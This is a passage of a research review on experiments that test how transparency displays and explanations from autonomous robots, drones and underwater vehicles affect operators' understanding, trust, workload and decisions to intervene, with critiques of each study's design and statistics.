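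A more recent experiment found benefits on every measure. In *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave 22 undergraduates two tasks. In one, adapted from a 2021 study by Bhaskara and others, an assistant recommended vehicles for a search. Its calculations were reliable, but late information sometimes changed which vehicle was best. In the other, participants watched four readings from a system that kept a ship on course and responded with one of five options ranging from "OK" to "Full takeover".

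With the fuller displays, average accuracy across the tasks rose from about 75 to 82 per cent, and workload ratings fell from about 42 to 36. But these displays also did some of the participants' work. In the search task, participants always had the formulas for the vehicles' scores, and the fuller display also showed the calculations. In the ship task, the fuller display analysed the abnormal readings to help with diagnosis. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from this help and not from a better understanding of the automation.

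Xu and colleagues report accuracy on the ship task as a single score, so a participant who took over unnecessarily could score the same as one who failed to take over when needed. The task could have measured these errors separately.

In a separate experiment with 12 undergraduates, monitoring two systems at once raised workload ratings from about 40 to 48 and reduced self-rated situation awareness, although the total number of tasks stayed the same. Anyone who wants one person to supervise more vehicles has to weigh these effects against the benefits of a better display.

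### Experiments on understanding

Some researchers test whether participants understand a moving vehicle without asking them to approve its decisions. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) had 45 students monitor a simulated ground robot that travelled with a squad of soldiers. One group saw the robot's current status. A second also saw the areas of the map that would help or hinder it, and a third saw projections and uncertainty as well.

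Participants' answers to questions about the robot showed no significant differences in situation awareness between the groups. Trust rose during the experiment only in the group that saw the helpful and hazardous areas without the projections. With so few people per group, Boyce and colleagues could easily have missed a modest effect, but their results show that trust can rise without a detectable improvement in understanding.

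In 2016, Selkowitz and colleagues tested four displays for the same robot. Bhaskara reports that adding projected outcomes helped participants understand the robot's reasoning and predict what would happen, but did not help them perceive its current state. When the display also showed uncertainty, scores were no longer significantly higher than with the simpler displays. Bhaskara takes this as evidence that people can have too much information. That may be right, but scores with uncertainty were not significantly lower than scores without it, so there is little evidence that showing uncertainty did harm.

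In a 2024 experiment by Van de Merwe and colleagues, 34 navigators worked with an autonomous collision-avoidance system while the researchers varied the transparency of the display and the complexity of the situation. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* reports that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. Because the participants were navigators, inexperience with ships is unlikely to explain the results. Still, understanding a ship's plan is only part of deciding whether to take over, and Madsen and colleagues saw signs of passive decision-making with similar layers of information.

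The US Army set a numerical target for understanding. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2*, Perelman, Lakhmani and Wright (2020) describe an effort to improve crews' understanding of robotic combat vehicles by at least 25 per cent. The programme was due to demonstrate the increase by the end of the 2019 financial year. The researchers defined four things for crews to understand:

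- actions: what the vehicle is doing now, its status and its location
- intentions: the sequence of actions it needs to reach its goals
- goals: the state the crew wants to achieve
- general reasoning: the methods and prior information it uses, and their limits

The test compared crews who used the existing interface with crews who used each of four planned additions: a route planner with a display for comparing options, touch and sound cues, a system that turned laser-sensor data into touch signals, and guides for keeping vehicles in formation. It took place in a laboratory with 14 crew stations.

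Perelman and colleagues describe the project's goals and methods but not its results, so the 25 per cent is a target, not evidence of what the new displays achieved. The target is also relative to the starting score. Crews who improved from 40 to 50 per cent correct answers would meet it but still misunderstand the vehicle half the time, while crews who improved from 80 to 95 per cent would fall short.

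### Drawing plans and uncertainty

Displays with the same information can differ in how easily an operator can use it. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human-Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) describes ways to show an agent's plans, reasoning and expected results. The visualizations in the experiments above fall broadly into routes, comparisons and marks for uncertainty.

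The RoboLeader map drew the planned route as a solid line and the proposed detour as a dashed one, so participants could see both before deciding on the detour. For an underwater vehicle, a dashed line up to the surface and back to the survey route would show that the climb is temporary.

A comparison shows what the operator would gain and lose by choosing differently. Mercado and colleagues used a wheel divided into wedges, whose sizes and colours represented factors such as speed and coverage. Cha and colleagues show the next version of that interface, which placed plans A and B side by side. They also include displays of a Pareto frontier, the set of plans that cannot improve on one measure without getting worse on another. A faster route and one that saves fuel may both belong to the set, while a route that is slower and uses more fuel than either does not.

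Such a comparison could also help an operator who is thinking of aborting a mission, by showing the projected results of aborting and continuing side by side. In the adviser experiments, people compared one plan with another, so the researchers did not test this use.

A display can show uncertainty with faded shapes or with words. In the display that Selkowitz and colleagues tested, solid red blocks represented the resources the robot expected to use. One solid block next to a half-transparent one meant the robot would certainly use a small amount and might use a moderate amount. A larger, fainter area around a hazard meant the hazard's position was uncertain. These marks are quick to read once people have learned them, but they don't show why the estimate is uncertain.

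Stowers and colleagues' interface stated in words both the uncertainty and the assumption the agent had made to deal with it, for example that searchers would find a missing man quickly. An operator who has just received a report of poor visibility can see that this assumption is doubtful. An equivalent message for a GPS fix might be "Return by 14:40 assumes a fix within 10 minutes".

Displays can also show the limits within which a system works. Cha and colleagues describe ecological interface design, which aims to fit a display to the limits of human perception and action and make problems easier to solve. In a study by Jamieson, petrochemical operators diagnosed faults better with such an interface than with the existing display. This is encouraging because diagnosing a fault, unlike a higher trust score, directly helps an operator decide whether to step in.

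### Which effects recur

Bhaskara reviewed five studies, and a later review in *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* covers 17 and finds a generally favourable trend. In experiments where people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised its work, transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload. The results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had fitted the extra information into the main display.

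The table combines these findings with the individual experiments. "Convoy" refers to the first RoboLeader experiment.

| Outcome | Adding reasons | Adding projections, uncertainty or age |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice rejected | Less often for Mercado and colleagues, no clear change in the convoy | Little further change |
| Bad advice accepted | Less often in both | Less often with uncertainty, more often with age |
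| Situation awareness | No clear change for the squad robot, higher self-ratings for Xu and colleagues | Better with projections in one squad-robot study, no clear change in another |
| Workload | Usually unchanged | Usually unchanged |
| Decision time | Usually unchanged, longer in one route-planning experiment | Usually unchanged |
| Trust | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |

The most consistent benefit of showing people the automation's reasons is that they accept less bad advice. The evidence that they also reject less good advice is weaker and comes mainly from one experiment. Workload ratings were similar with and without reasons, which is useful to know because designers often worry that reasons will overload operators. But the experiments were small and don't prove that the extra reading adds no workload, especially for someone already supervising several vehicles.

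Results for trust vary more. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) summarises two studies in which trust rose with transparency but did not rise further when the display added uncertainty. In the convoy experiment, trust was lowest among people who saw the recommendation and the reason for it, but nothing else. Because the aim is calibrated trust, neither higher nor lower trust is necessarily an improvement.

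The studies in the reviews are also not all independent of each other. Chen, the lead author of the SAT model, co-wrote several of those Bhaskara reviewed. This doesn't make the results wrong, but experiments by other groups are stronger evidence because they are less likely to share the same assumptions and designs.

### From the simulator to a working vehicle

Most participants were students or others of about the same age, with a few hours' experience of the system. The convoy participants trained for about 90 minutes and had to score 90 per cent on a test to take part. That is enough training to learn the icons, but not to build the detailed mental model of someone who has supervised a vehicle for years. Giving reasons may help novices more, because experts already know why a vehicle surfaces. But experts could also make better use of a reason, because they know when it doesn't fit.

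Participants also had more time than many operators have. They had 15 seconds to acknowledge RoboLeader's suggestion, and the simulation then paused until they decided. An operator watching an approaching ship has to read the display while the situation changes. Bhaskara called for experiments on whether time pressure or extra work would reduce the benefits of transparency.

The explanations were unusually reliable. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. Xu and colleagues' assistant calculated correctly but lacked the latest information. People could catch such errors by comparing a true reason with recent news. This would be much harder if a faulty sensor had produced the reason, or if a surrogate model had described the wrong behaviour. These experiments therefore can't show how often a convincing but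 false explanation would lead people to leave a failing vehicle alone.

Fuller displays usually differed in both the amount and the kind of information they contained. When performance improved, the cause could have been the reasoning, more time spent looking at the screen, or a calculation that the participant no longer had to do. Researchers could separate these effects by keeping the number of words the same and changing only their content. They could also test an action with its projected outcome but no reasoning, which Chen and colleagues suggested for operators in a hurry. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested this combination. The studies are also hard to compare because the level above reasoning meant projected outcomes in one, uncertainty in another and the age of a report in a third.

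Errors were also far more common in the simulator than they would be in a vehicle fit for service. A third of RoboLeader's suggestions were wrong. When the display included reasons, participants rejected 81 per cent of the bad suggestions and 9 per cent of the good ones, so about four in five of their rejections were correct. If an operator rejected good and bad decisions at the same rates, but only 10 of the vehicle's 1,000 decisions were wrong, he would correct about 8 of those 10 and interrupt about 91 of the 990 sound ones. More than nine in ten of his interventions would be unnecessary, even with the best of the three displays. He would probably learn to intervene less often. He would then interrupt fewer sound decisions but might also miss more of the wrong ones.

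## Experiments on the wording, length and timing of explanations

An operator who sees a vehicle spiral upward might read only "GPS fix". A longer message could add the position error and the mission's rules, or list several possible causes. It could appear as the climb begins or only when the operator asks for it. Researchers have compared such choices by having people watch, read about or work with robots, usually simulated ones. They mostly use four measures:

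- preference: which explanation people like better, or how satisfied they are with it
- self-rated understanding: how well people think they understand the system
- tested understanding: how well they answer questions that have a right answer
- trust: how far they say they would rely on the system

A person can prefer an explanation that teaches them nothing, or feel sure of a wrong answer, so a gain on one measure doesn't imply a gain on another. None of the four is a count of interventions.

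### Several brief reasons or one detailed reason

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues turned the expert commentary behind MIRIAM, their chat interface, into a tree, with general reasons at the top and more specific ones below. When an operator asks "why?", the software compares the tree with the mission so far to find the possible reasons and a confidence level for each. Confidence above 80 per cent counts as high, and below 40 per cent as low. The software words its answers using fixed templates, because customers such as the military preferred consistent wording.

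The researchers then varied two properties of the explanations. The terms come from work by Kulesza and colleagues on song recommendations.

- Soundness is how closely an explanation follows the full model of the system. A highly sound explanation in MIRIAM uses the detailed reasons at the bottom of the tree, and a less sound one uses only the top layer.
- Completeness is how much of the model the explanation covers. A highly complete explanation in MIRIAM gives every reason that is still possible, and a less complete one gives only the likeliest.

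The table condenses MIRIAM's answers to an operator who asks why the vehicle is spiralling up, and asks again after it has reached its survey area, Survey0.

| Style | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Several detailed reasons (high soundness, high completeness) | GPS fix at the start of Survey0, for better data (medium confidence), or transit to the safe depth of 5 m (medium confidence) | GPS fix at the start of Survey0, for better data (high confidence) |
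| One detailed reason (high soundness, low completeness) | GPS fix at the start of Survey0, for better data (medium confidence) | The same, with high confidence |
| Several brief reasons (low soundness, high completeness) | GPS fix (medium confidence), or transit to safe depth (medium confidence) | GPS fix (high confidence) |

The researchers did not test explanations that give a single brief reason, because they thought these would omit too much. The plain "GPS fix" message is an explanation of this kind, so the study provides no evidence about it.

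The participants were 21 specialists in software for underwater vehicles, including operators and engineers, and seven saw each style. Each watched three videos of an operator questioning the system and, after each video, rated how much the explanations had helped them understand what the vehicles were doing and how they work.

| Average score | Several detailed reasons | One detailed reason | Several brief reasons |
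|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding (of 7) | 5.31 | 5.00 | 5.86 |
| Satisfaction (of 7) | 5.56 | 5.51 | 6.06 |
| Trust (of 100) | 76.7 | 68.4 | 72.0 |

Explanations that gave several brief reasons were rated best for understanding and satisfaction, while those that gave several detailed reasons earned the most trust. Only the differences in understanding were statistically significant, and even these are less certain than they look. The reported Kruskal-Wallis statistic, which measures how much the groups differ in rank, is 17.8 for the combined understanding score. With three groups of seven people, a value that high would require almost no overlap between the groups, but their scores overlapped widely. The analysis probably counted several ratings from the same person as separate observations, which exaggerates statistical significance.

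Brief reasons may have been enough because these participants already knew the vehicles well. Before the videos, they rated their own understanding above 6 out of 7. A novice might not know why a vehicle would want a GPS fix at the start of a survey, and so could need the detail. In Kulesza and colleagues' study, whose participants had no special training, explanations that were both highly sound and highly complete did best, though the groups were too small for a statistical test.

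In one video, the likeliest reason changed between the operator's two questions. People who had seen a list already knew of both possibilities, but people who had seen a single reason got a different one the second time. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that this may explain the low trust in that group. By the third video, though, the same group gave the highest ratings for understanding how the vehicles work, so the styles might rank differently after a season of use.

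A list can also mislead an operator who suspects a fault. Both reasons in the sample answer are harmless. If the expert's tree has no branch for a leak, the software can't list one, just as a surrogate model can't report a malfunction it has no category for. The operator may still take a "complete" list to mean that a leak is unlikely. Adding a line such as "fault not ruled out" would prevent this but make the answer a few words longer.

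### Recounting what happened before a failure

MIRIAM's videos show the system explaining a working vehicle. *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Robb, Liu and Hastie, 2023) studied explanations of failures and tested whether people understood them. The analysis covered responses from 238 members of the public who watched videos of a simulated inspection robot at a petrol station. The videos showed two successful missions, to familiarise people with the task, and five failed ones. After each video, participants chose what had happened from a list and said how confident they were. They then read the robot's explanation and answered again.

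The explanations combined three elements. For a robot with a low battery, they were roughly as follows:

- action: it could not continue on its planned path
- history: it had left its starting point and then slowed to a stop
- context: it was low on power after working hard

A control group read only a restatement of the robot's goal. The table shows how the other groups compared with it.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Confidence | Trust |
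|---|---|---|---|
| Action | No significant change | No clear change | No clear difference |
| Action and history | No significant change | Higher | No clear difference |
| Action and context | Higher | Higher | No clear difference |
| Action, history and context | Higher | Higher | Higher |

When the explanation gave history without context, people became more confident in their answers but no more accurate, and if anything slightly less so. An equivalent message for the GPS case, similar to many status logs, would be "Left Area 1 at 14:02, followed route, began climbing at 14:16". It doesn't explain why the vehicle is climbing, but on this evidence it could make the operator more confident in whatever he had already guessed.

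Accuracy on the test of understanding rose whenever an explanation included the context, which accounted for most of the benefit. This is unsurprising because the context almost stated the right answer. The result is still useful, but the researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, and a real robot would have to know what went wrong to produce them itself.

Trust was highest when the explanation had all three elements. Robb and colleagues see this as a way to rebuild trust after an error. But these robots had just failed five missions, and an operator who knows that a robot runs out of power when it works hard has good reason to trust it less on the next long job.

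### Brief and detailed explanations when two things happen at once

An operator who supervises several vehicles may be able to manage one long explanation, but can receive two or more at once. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) first had 26 students review recordings of a display for drone missions. Each drone's explanation appeared in a box showing its actions, the reasons for them and changes such as a new altitude. When several events happened together, 83 per cent of the students could not understand or check them all.

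The researchers then put a short message beside each drone on the map that gave an event and the drone's response to it, such as flying lower and slower because of mist. They reserved the detailed box for decisions in which the drone's confidence fell below a set level.

They tested the new display with 78 online workers who had no drone experience and seven people with drone expertise. Each online worker watched one video of about 90 seconds, and the experts watched all five videos. In two of the videos, one drone correctly detected a person and began to follow them while another reported mist that wasn't there. Of the online workers, 64 per cent were aware of both events and the drones' responses when the explanations were brief, compared with 48 per cent when they were detailed. Only a quarter of those who saw the detailed version noticed that the drone had switched from searching to tracking.

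This fits the students' experience, but it is weak evidence on its own. Different people watched the two videos, and the researchers report no significance test. If the 78 workers were spread evenly over the five videos, each video had about 16 viewers, so a gap of 16 percentage points is two or three people. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang say the brief explanations reduced mental load, but median workload ratings were 86 with brief explanations and 84.5 with detailed ones.

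Participants could also be aware of both events without supervising the drones well. With the brief explanations, six of the seven experts knew what both drones were doing, but only two noticed that one drone was doing the wrong thing. When two events coincided, only about 20 per cent of the online workers said they had looked at both drones' video. Checking whether two short messages are true takes an operator much longer than reading them.

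Choosing between brief and detailed explanations based on the system's own confidence also gives the operator the least evidence when the system is confident but wrong. The false report of mist, for example, came with a brief explanation because the drone was supposedly confident. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend also considering how much damage a wrong decision could do, which would help. A false report of mist wastes a little time, while following the wrong object could mean missing a victim.

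The display worked best when it signalled that a drone needed help. In one video, a drone's command to return home failed, and a blinking icon and text showed that it needed manual control. Six of the seven experts noticed and said they would have taken over. They had no controls, so the result shows only what they said they would do, but it suggests that a very short message can prompt a correct intervention when a vehicle detects its own failure.

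### Whether explanations made people accept a false detection

In another of the five videos, a drone mistakes an object on the ground for a person and starts following it. Five of the seven experts believed a person was there. The online workers who watched this video got 23 per cent of the questions about the mission right, compared with 62.5 per cent for those who watched a drone respond correctly to real mist. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse.

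The experiment can't show that the explanation led viewers to believe the drone's false detection of a person, because the display explained the drone's action in every video. Testing this would have required showing the same false detection to other people without an explanation. If most of them also believed a person was there, the explanation would not be the cause.

There are other plausible causes. Across all five videos, 15 comments came from online workers who had trouble recognising objects in the drones' video, and ten of these concerned the false detection. A viewer who can't make out the object must rely mostly on the drone's report. Most of these viewers did look at the video, or said they wanted to, so they probably hadn't simply stopped checking. Their low scores may also overstate the problem, because someone who believes the falsely detected person is there will probably get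 several related questions wrong.

The claim could still be right. In the convoy experiment by Wright and colleagues, which did include a group that was given no reasons, people who saw reasons accepted far fewer bad suggestions. But those participants could check the reasons against messages from a commander, while the drone viewers had a small, unclear picture and a minute and a half. An explanation may help people catch errors when they have something reliable to check it against, but make errors more persuasive when they don't. An experiment could test this by varying both the explanation and the quality of the video.

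### Contrastive explanations, full explanations and none

Winikoff's algorithm shortens an explanation to what distinguishes the system's action from an alternative. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, he also reports a survey in which participants read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Depending on their group, they saw full explanations, contrastive explanations or only a description of what the system did. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive versions side by side.

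After Winikoff removed people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust, 104 responses remained.

| Measure | Contrastive compared with full | Explanation compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Contrastive in two scenarios, full in two, no clear preference in two | Not measured |
| Self-rated understanding | Higher in one scenario of six | Not measured |
| Trust | Higher for both systems | No significant difference |
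| Belief that the system acted correctly | Higher in two scenarios of six | Lower with full explanations in two scenarios of six |

With contrastive explanations, median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone. With full explanations, it was between 3.0 and 3.2 for both systems, and with no explanation, it was 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone. Trust was higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones, but neither kind was significantly better than no explanation.

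Winikoff speculates that long or complex explanations reduce trust and confidence. People may also find more to disagree with when they read more reasons. Someone who accepts that a drone changed course may object on learning that it ranked one goal above another. The systems in the scenarios were meant to be trustworthy, so the extra doubt was misplaced and would give a supervisor more reason to interrupt a working system. But the survey included no failing system, so it can't show whether contrastive explanations would also raise trust in a drone that had made a mistake. If they did, supervisors would more often fail to intervene when they should.

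Some of the smaller findings may be due to chance. Winikoff tested self-rated understanding separately in six scenarios, and the result in one narrowly passed the usual 5 per cent threshold. With six independent tests and no real effect, the probability of at least one such result is $1 - 0.95^6$, or about 0.26. The results for trust are stronger because they held for both systems. However, he excluded 27 people because their answers to two sets of trust questions disagreed, and excluding people based on the outcome being measured can distort a comparison.

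Preferences were probably divided because the software sometimes contrasted the action with an alternative nobody had in mind. In one scenario, the explanation contrasted using a spatula to flip a pancake with throwing the pancake to flip it. The algorithm left out that the pancake was ready, since this had to be true in either case, but it was probably what most readers wanted to know. They preferred the full explanation.

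### Sending explanations unasked or on request

MIRIAM explains a behaviour only when the operator asks. The operator has to work out what he needs to know, phrase the question, send it, watch for the answer and read it. Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, point out that if the explanation is sent unprompted, the operator only has to watch for it and read it. But too many unprompted explanations would leave the operator having to filter them, and could make him passive.

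They compared the two approaches in a search of a partly collapsed building, which they built in the video game Minecraft. A participant followed a robot's live video, marked victims and structural changes on a paper map, and exchanged text messages with the robot. The robot was really a trained researcher using scripted phrases. Sometimes it departed from the plan, for example by skipping two rooms because the team had already searched them. There were four conditions:

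- Always explain: the robot gave the reason for each departure without being asked.
- Explain if asked: it gave a reason only on request.
- Primed to ask: it gave a reason only on request, and participants had some training in asking questions.
- Never explain: it answered requests for a reason with a polite refusal.

The researchers added the training because most people in a pilot test would not ask the robot for information. This is a problem for any display that relies on a "why?" button, including one that meets the IEEE standard's third level for users. An operator about to abort a mission may have a stronger motive to ask than someone wondering about a skipped room, but may also feel there is no time.

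Trained participants exchanged more messages with the robot than those who received explanations automatically, but they did not rescue more effectively or draw more accurate maps. Chiou and colleagues found that performance and shared awareness were best when the robot sent information unasked and gave a moderate amount of explanation. Map accuracy tests understanding, so it is better evidence than a rating. However, the robot made no mistakes, so participants never had to decide whether an explanation was a good reason to step in.

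"Moderate" is too vague for a designer to apply directly. The right amount presumably depends on how many vehicles the operator supervises and how often those vehicles do something surprising.

### Explaining once or as the task goes on

A system can give an unrequested explanation before an action or during it. In *Levels of explanation* (Kumar, Keidar and Edan, 2024), 60 students helped a telepresence robot through a mock clinic. The robot drove itself until it met an obstacle, then told the student how to steer around it. Each student received three versions of the instructions: detailed steps during the manoeuvre, brief steps during the manoeuvre, and a brief outline beforehand. Half the students had 70 seconds to pass each obstacle, and half had no time limit.

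Under the time limit, students given step-by-step instructions, whether brief or detailed, had fewer collisions and wrong movements and more trust than students given the outline. The brief steps and the outline differed mainly in timing, so the better results with brief steps suggest that timing mattered. Detailed steps also did well under time pressure, although Kumar and colleagues had expected brief ones to work best. Without a time limit, students given detailed steps had the fewest collisions and asked for the fewest clarifications.

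Detail was less of a burden here than in the multi-drone videos, probably because there was one robot and the student needed each instruction immediately. The instructions also told the student how to steer rather than explaining a decision. Remembering a sequence of turns while driving is much harder than remembering that a vehicle surfaces for GPS fixes, so the study is weak evidence against explaining such rules before a mission. A driver who has to take over from an automated car faces a different timing problem, because the warning must arrive before the hazard.

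### Explanations that change over time

An operator who has read the reason for ten GPS fixes may not need it for the eleventh. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022), in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, tested a robot that adapted its messages in this way. In an online game, 72 people each worked with one of four versions of a rescue robot:

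- The silent robot sent a message only when it needed help.
- The transparent robot also reported what it was doing, such as moving to a particular area to search it.
- The explainable robot added reasons, such as that this was the closest unsearched area.
- The adaptive robot generally gave each reason once and then reported only the action. In the last five minutes of a ten-minute task, it sent only the most important messages.

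The researchers paused each task twice to ask participants eight questions about the robot, such as where it was and which victims it had found. They used the answers to measure how well participants understood the robot, and also asked participants to rate their own understanding.

Communication in general increased trust and self-rated understanding, with no evidence of extra workload. Tested understanding, however, was higher than with the silent robot only when the robot always gave reasons, and only in the task where person and robot depended heavily on each other. The adaptive robot did not produce this gain, so repeating a reason may have some value even when the reader has seen it before.

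Verhagen and colleagues also measured one behaviour, how often participants who found a victim left the rescue to the robot. Explanations made them do this more often. This resembles correct restraint, because the robot could do the job. But the robot never tried and failed to carry a victim, so the experiment can't show whether the same people would have left a victim to a robot that was failing.

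Explanations can also adapt by becoming more general as the person gains experience. A student paper from Delft University of Technology, *How do adaptive explanations that become more abstract over time*, compared this approach with fixed explanations among 40 participants and found no significant difference in supervision or trust. With two groups of 20, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.9 standard deviations, so it could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

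Omitting a familiar reason could mislead operators, a risk these experiments did not test. After ten climbs for a GPS fix, a display might stop giving the reason and show only "climbing". If the eleventh climb is due to a leak, the operator will probably assume it is for another GPS fix. The software should shorten a message only after confirming that the reason has not changed. It also needs to track who has read the earlier messages, because an operator who starts a shift at the eleventh climb has not seen the first ten.

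### From a rating to a decision

A small change to these experiments would show whether the wording of an explanation affects interventions. Robb and colleagues' participants said what had happened to the robot, once before reading its explanation and once after. They could also have said each time whether they would leave the robot alone, wait or take over. Some of the videos would have to show robots that were working properly but doing something surprising, such as turning back to recharge.

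The explanation with history but no context would be the most informative to test, because it made people more confident without making them more accurate. An operator who wrongly suspects a fault might abort sooner, and one who wrongly assumes all is well might wait longer, so the explanation could increase both unnecessary and missed interventions.

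## Experiments that count interventions

The researchers in this section mostly recorded what operators did: the commands they gave, the advice they rejected, and the attention they took from another task to watch a robot. Questionnaires alone leave open how people would act at the controls. None of the researchers varied an explanation and then counted both unnecessary and missed interventions in a vehicle's actions, so no single experiment shows whether better reports reduce unnecessary intervention. But some of the experiments show how to tell whether an intervention was needed, which is the hardest part of counting either kind.

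### Attention taken from another task

An operator who keeps glancing at a vehicle loses time for other work, even if he never interrupts the vehicle. In *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) measured this lost time by giving 60 people two tasks at once. Each participant played Snake, a computer game they could not pause, while a small robot drove for about a minute across a map divided into squares. The participant also pressed a button whenever the robot entered a certain type of square, such as a comet on a map of space.

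The researchers told half the participants only when to press the button. They told the other half that the robot "is programmed to avoid the comets" and that they should press the button if it hit one anyway. Everyone watched three runs on three maps. One run had no error, one had an error near the start and one had an error near the end. Pressing the button made a computer beep while the robot kept driving, so participants could report an error but not correct it.

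Across all three runs, the explanation made no significant difference to how well people played. On the first two maps, people who had the explanation pressed more keys and lost fewer games, which suggests they watched the robot less. By the third map, this difference had disappeared. The change from map to map was statistically significant for both measures, but the difference on any single map was not. Rosenthal and Carter conclude that an explanation helps make up for a robot's unfamiliarity. This is plausible, but the maps always came in the same order, so something about the third map could also have removed the difference.

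People with the explanation watched less and were no slower to report errors. Designers hope for this combination, but the experiment could hardly have revealed a loss of vigilance, because the errors were easy to see and participants generally reported them quickly and accurately. Each participant also knew exactly which squares counted as errors, whereas the operator of a spiralling underwater vehicle has to work out whether the spiral is an error.

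The explanation also made the robot seem somewhat more reliable than it was. It suggested that the robot would normally avoid the squares, but the robot entered a square during two of the three runs. If the errors had been harder to spot, people who relied on the explanation might have missed more of them.

### Turning round to look at a robot

Zhu (2020), in *Effects of Proactive Explanations by Autonomous Systems on Human-Robot Trust*, measured attention more directly, by filming people from behind. Participants played a game on a screen in which they had to spend red, pink, orange and blue resources. A robot behind them collected one colour at a time by turning to face the matching block, and the participant had to turn round to see which. Every 45 seconds, the robot chose again using the rule

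$$\text{next colour} = \arg\min_{c}\ \frac{\text{collected}_c}{\text{needed}_c}$$

so it picked the colour with the smallest supply relative to need. Each participant worked with the robot in three conditions. In one it changed colour silently, in another it announced the new colour, and in the third it also gave the reason, which was always that the player was low on that colour and might need a lot of it. The table shows averages for the 17 people with usable video.

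| Robot's announcement | Share of time spent turned round | Turns per minute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.16% | 1.6 |
| Colour | 3.27% | 1.3 |
| Colour and reason | 2.49% | 1.0 |

When the robot's announcements included the reason, people spent 40 per cent less time watching it than when it was silent. One sentence in the thesis calls this an increase, but the averages clearly fall. The statistical evidence is mixed. Zhu used Bayes factors, which express how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another. The factor for an overall effect of the announcements on watching time was 1.05, so the data were about equally likely with or without an effect. Comparing only silence with the full announcement gave a factor of 23, which researchers usually consider strong evidence.

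The order of the conditions may have widened that gap. Of the 21 participants whose data Zhu analysed, 15 met the silent robot immediately after the one that gave reasons. They may have turned round more often with the silent robot because they had come to expect announcements.

If the fall is real, the simplest explanation is that a participant who hears "I am going to collect red resources" no longer needs to turn round to find out the colour. Several participants told Zhu this afterwards. This explanation doesn't require any change in trust. However, if the robot announced red and then faced the blue block, someone who had stopped turning round would not notice. Zhu did not test such a fault.

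The trust scores can't settle the matter either. They rose when the robot made announcements, but 3 of the questionnaire's 14 items cover how often the robot will provide feedback, provide appropriate information and communicate with people. A robot that talks will score higher on these items even if people rely on it no more than before.

Participants could also overrule the robot by pressing a button for another colour. Zhu analysed trust and monitoring but not these commands, the closest thing in the experiment to an intervention. Zhu could have used the robot's rule to judge whether they were necessary. An order to collect a colour that was already plentiful would usually have been unnecessary, unless the player was planning further ahead than the rule allowed for.

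### Why novices step in sooner

Operators differ in how long they wait to intervene when a robot has trouble. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) compared 11 novices, 11 people with some knowledge of robotics and 5 experienced users as they supervised a simulated robot exploring tunnels. All of them had the same display, which showed a map and the robot's planned path, camera images and status, so the experiment tests how intervention differs between operators but not whether explanations help.

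In each of four tunnels, the robot ran into a difficulty that the researchers had planned, such as getting stuck in a narrow passage. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint (a spot on the map for the robot to drive to), which ended the run. The researchers measured how long each person intervened before or after the robot had been stuck at the planned failure point for 10 seconds.

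Novices intervened significantly earlier than the other two groups. They reacted to obvious signs of trouble, such as a robot that had stopped or come close to a wall. People who knew more about robots tended to wait and see whether the robot would free itself. One participant waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes recovered in that time. An experienced user who had intervened in another tunnel later thought that the robot might have returned to the most efficient task by itself if they had been more patient. Jiang and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which novices gave more stop commands than experts did.

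After the sessions, the researchers ran the simulation forward from each waypoint to see how much of the tunnel the robot would explore. They compared this with the area it covered when nobody intervened. For one intervention, the comparison amounts to

$$B = A_{\text{with intervention}} - A_{\text{left alone}}$$

where $A$ is the area explored by the end of the run. If $B$ is zero or negative, the intervention was unnecessary at best. The operator who aborts a real mission never gets the second figure, and most experimenters don't calculate it either, so this is the most useful part of the study for anyone who wants to count unnecessary interventions.

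On average, the robot explored more area after an experienced or intermediate user intervened than it did alone. After a novice intervened, the area explored did not differ significantly from what the robot explored alone, and some novices' waypoints reduced it.

In the third tunnel, the robot did better alone than with people's help. It made its only serious mistake late in the run, when it chose a long passage it had already explored over a short new one. Only a few participants caught this. The result is hard to interpret because each participant could intervene only once. Placing a waypoint ended the run, so anyone who had done so earlier could not correct the later mistake, whereas in the field they could have stepped in again.

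The experiment gives average areas by group but not the number of interventions for which $B$ was negative, so it doesn't provide a rate of unnecessary interventions. Participants also had good reason to expect to intervene, because every tunnel contained a planned difficulty and they had been told to help when necessary. An operator whose vehicles usually work might wait longer before intervening.

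The differences between groups are also less certain than the published statistics imply. Each of the 27 participants did four runs, and the analysis appears to treat the resulting 108 runs as if they came from different people. Only five participants were experienced users, so one unusually patient person could shift that group's average considerably.

Confidence was a poor guide to skill. On a scale of 1 to 10, novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0, experienced users at 6.8 and intermediates at 4.2, though only 19 people answered. Most participants, and novices in particular, preferred the robot to ask for help. Such requests would spare novices from deciding when to intervene, which they do badly, but only for failures that the robot can detect. A robot whose software routes it through the long passage will not register this as a failure, so it will not ask for help.

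If experienced users wait because they know that the robot often frees itself, a displayed message such as "Stuck, reversing, will ask for help in 20 seconds" might give novices the same knowledge. To test this with Jiang and colleagues' method, researchers would only need to show the message to half the novices and calculate $B$ for each intervention.

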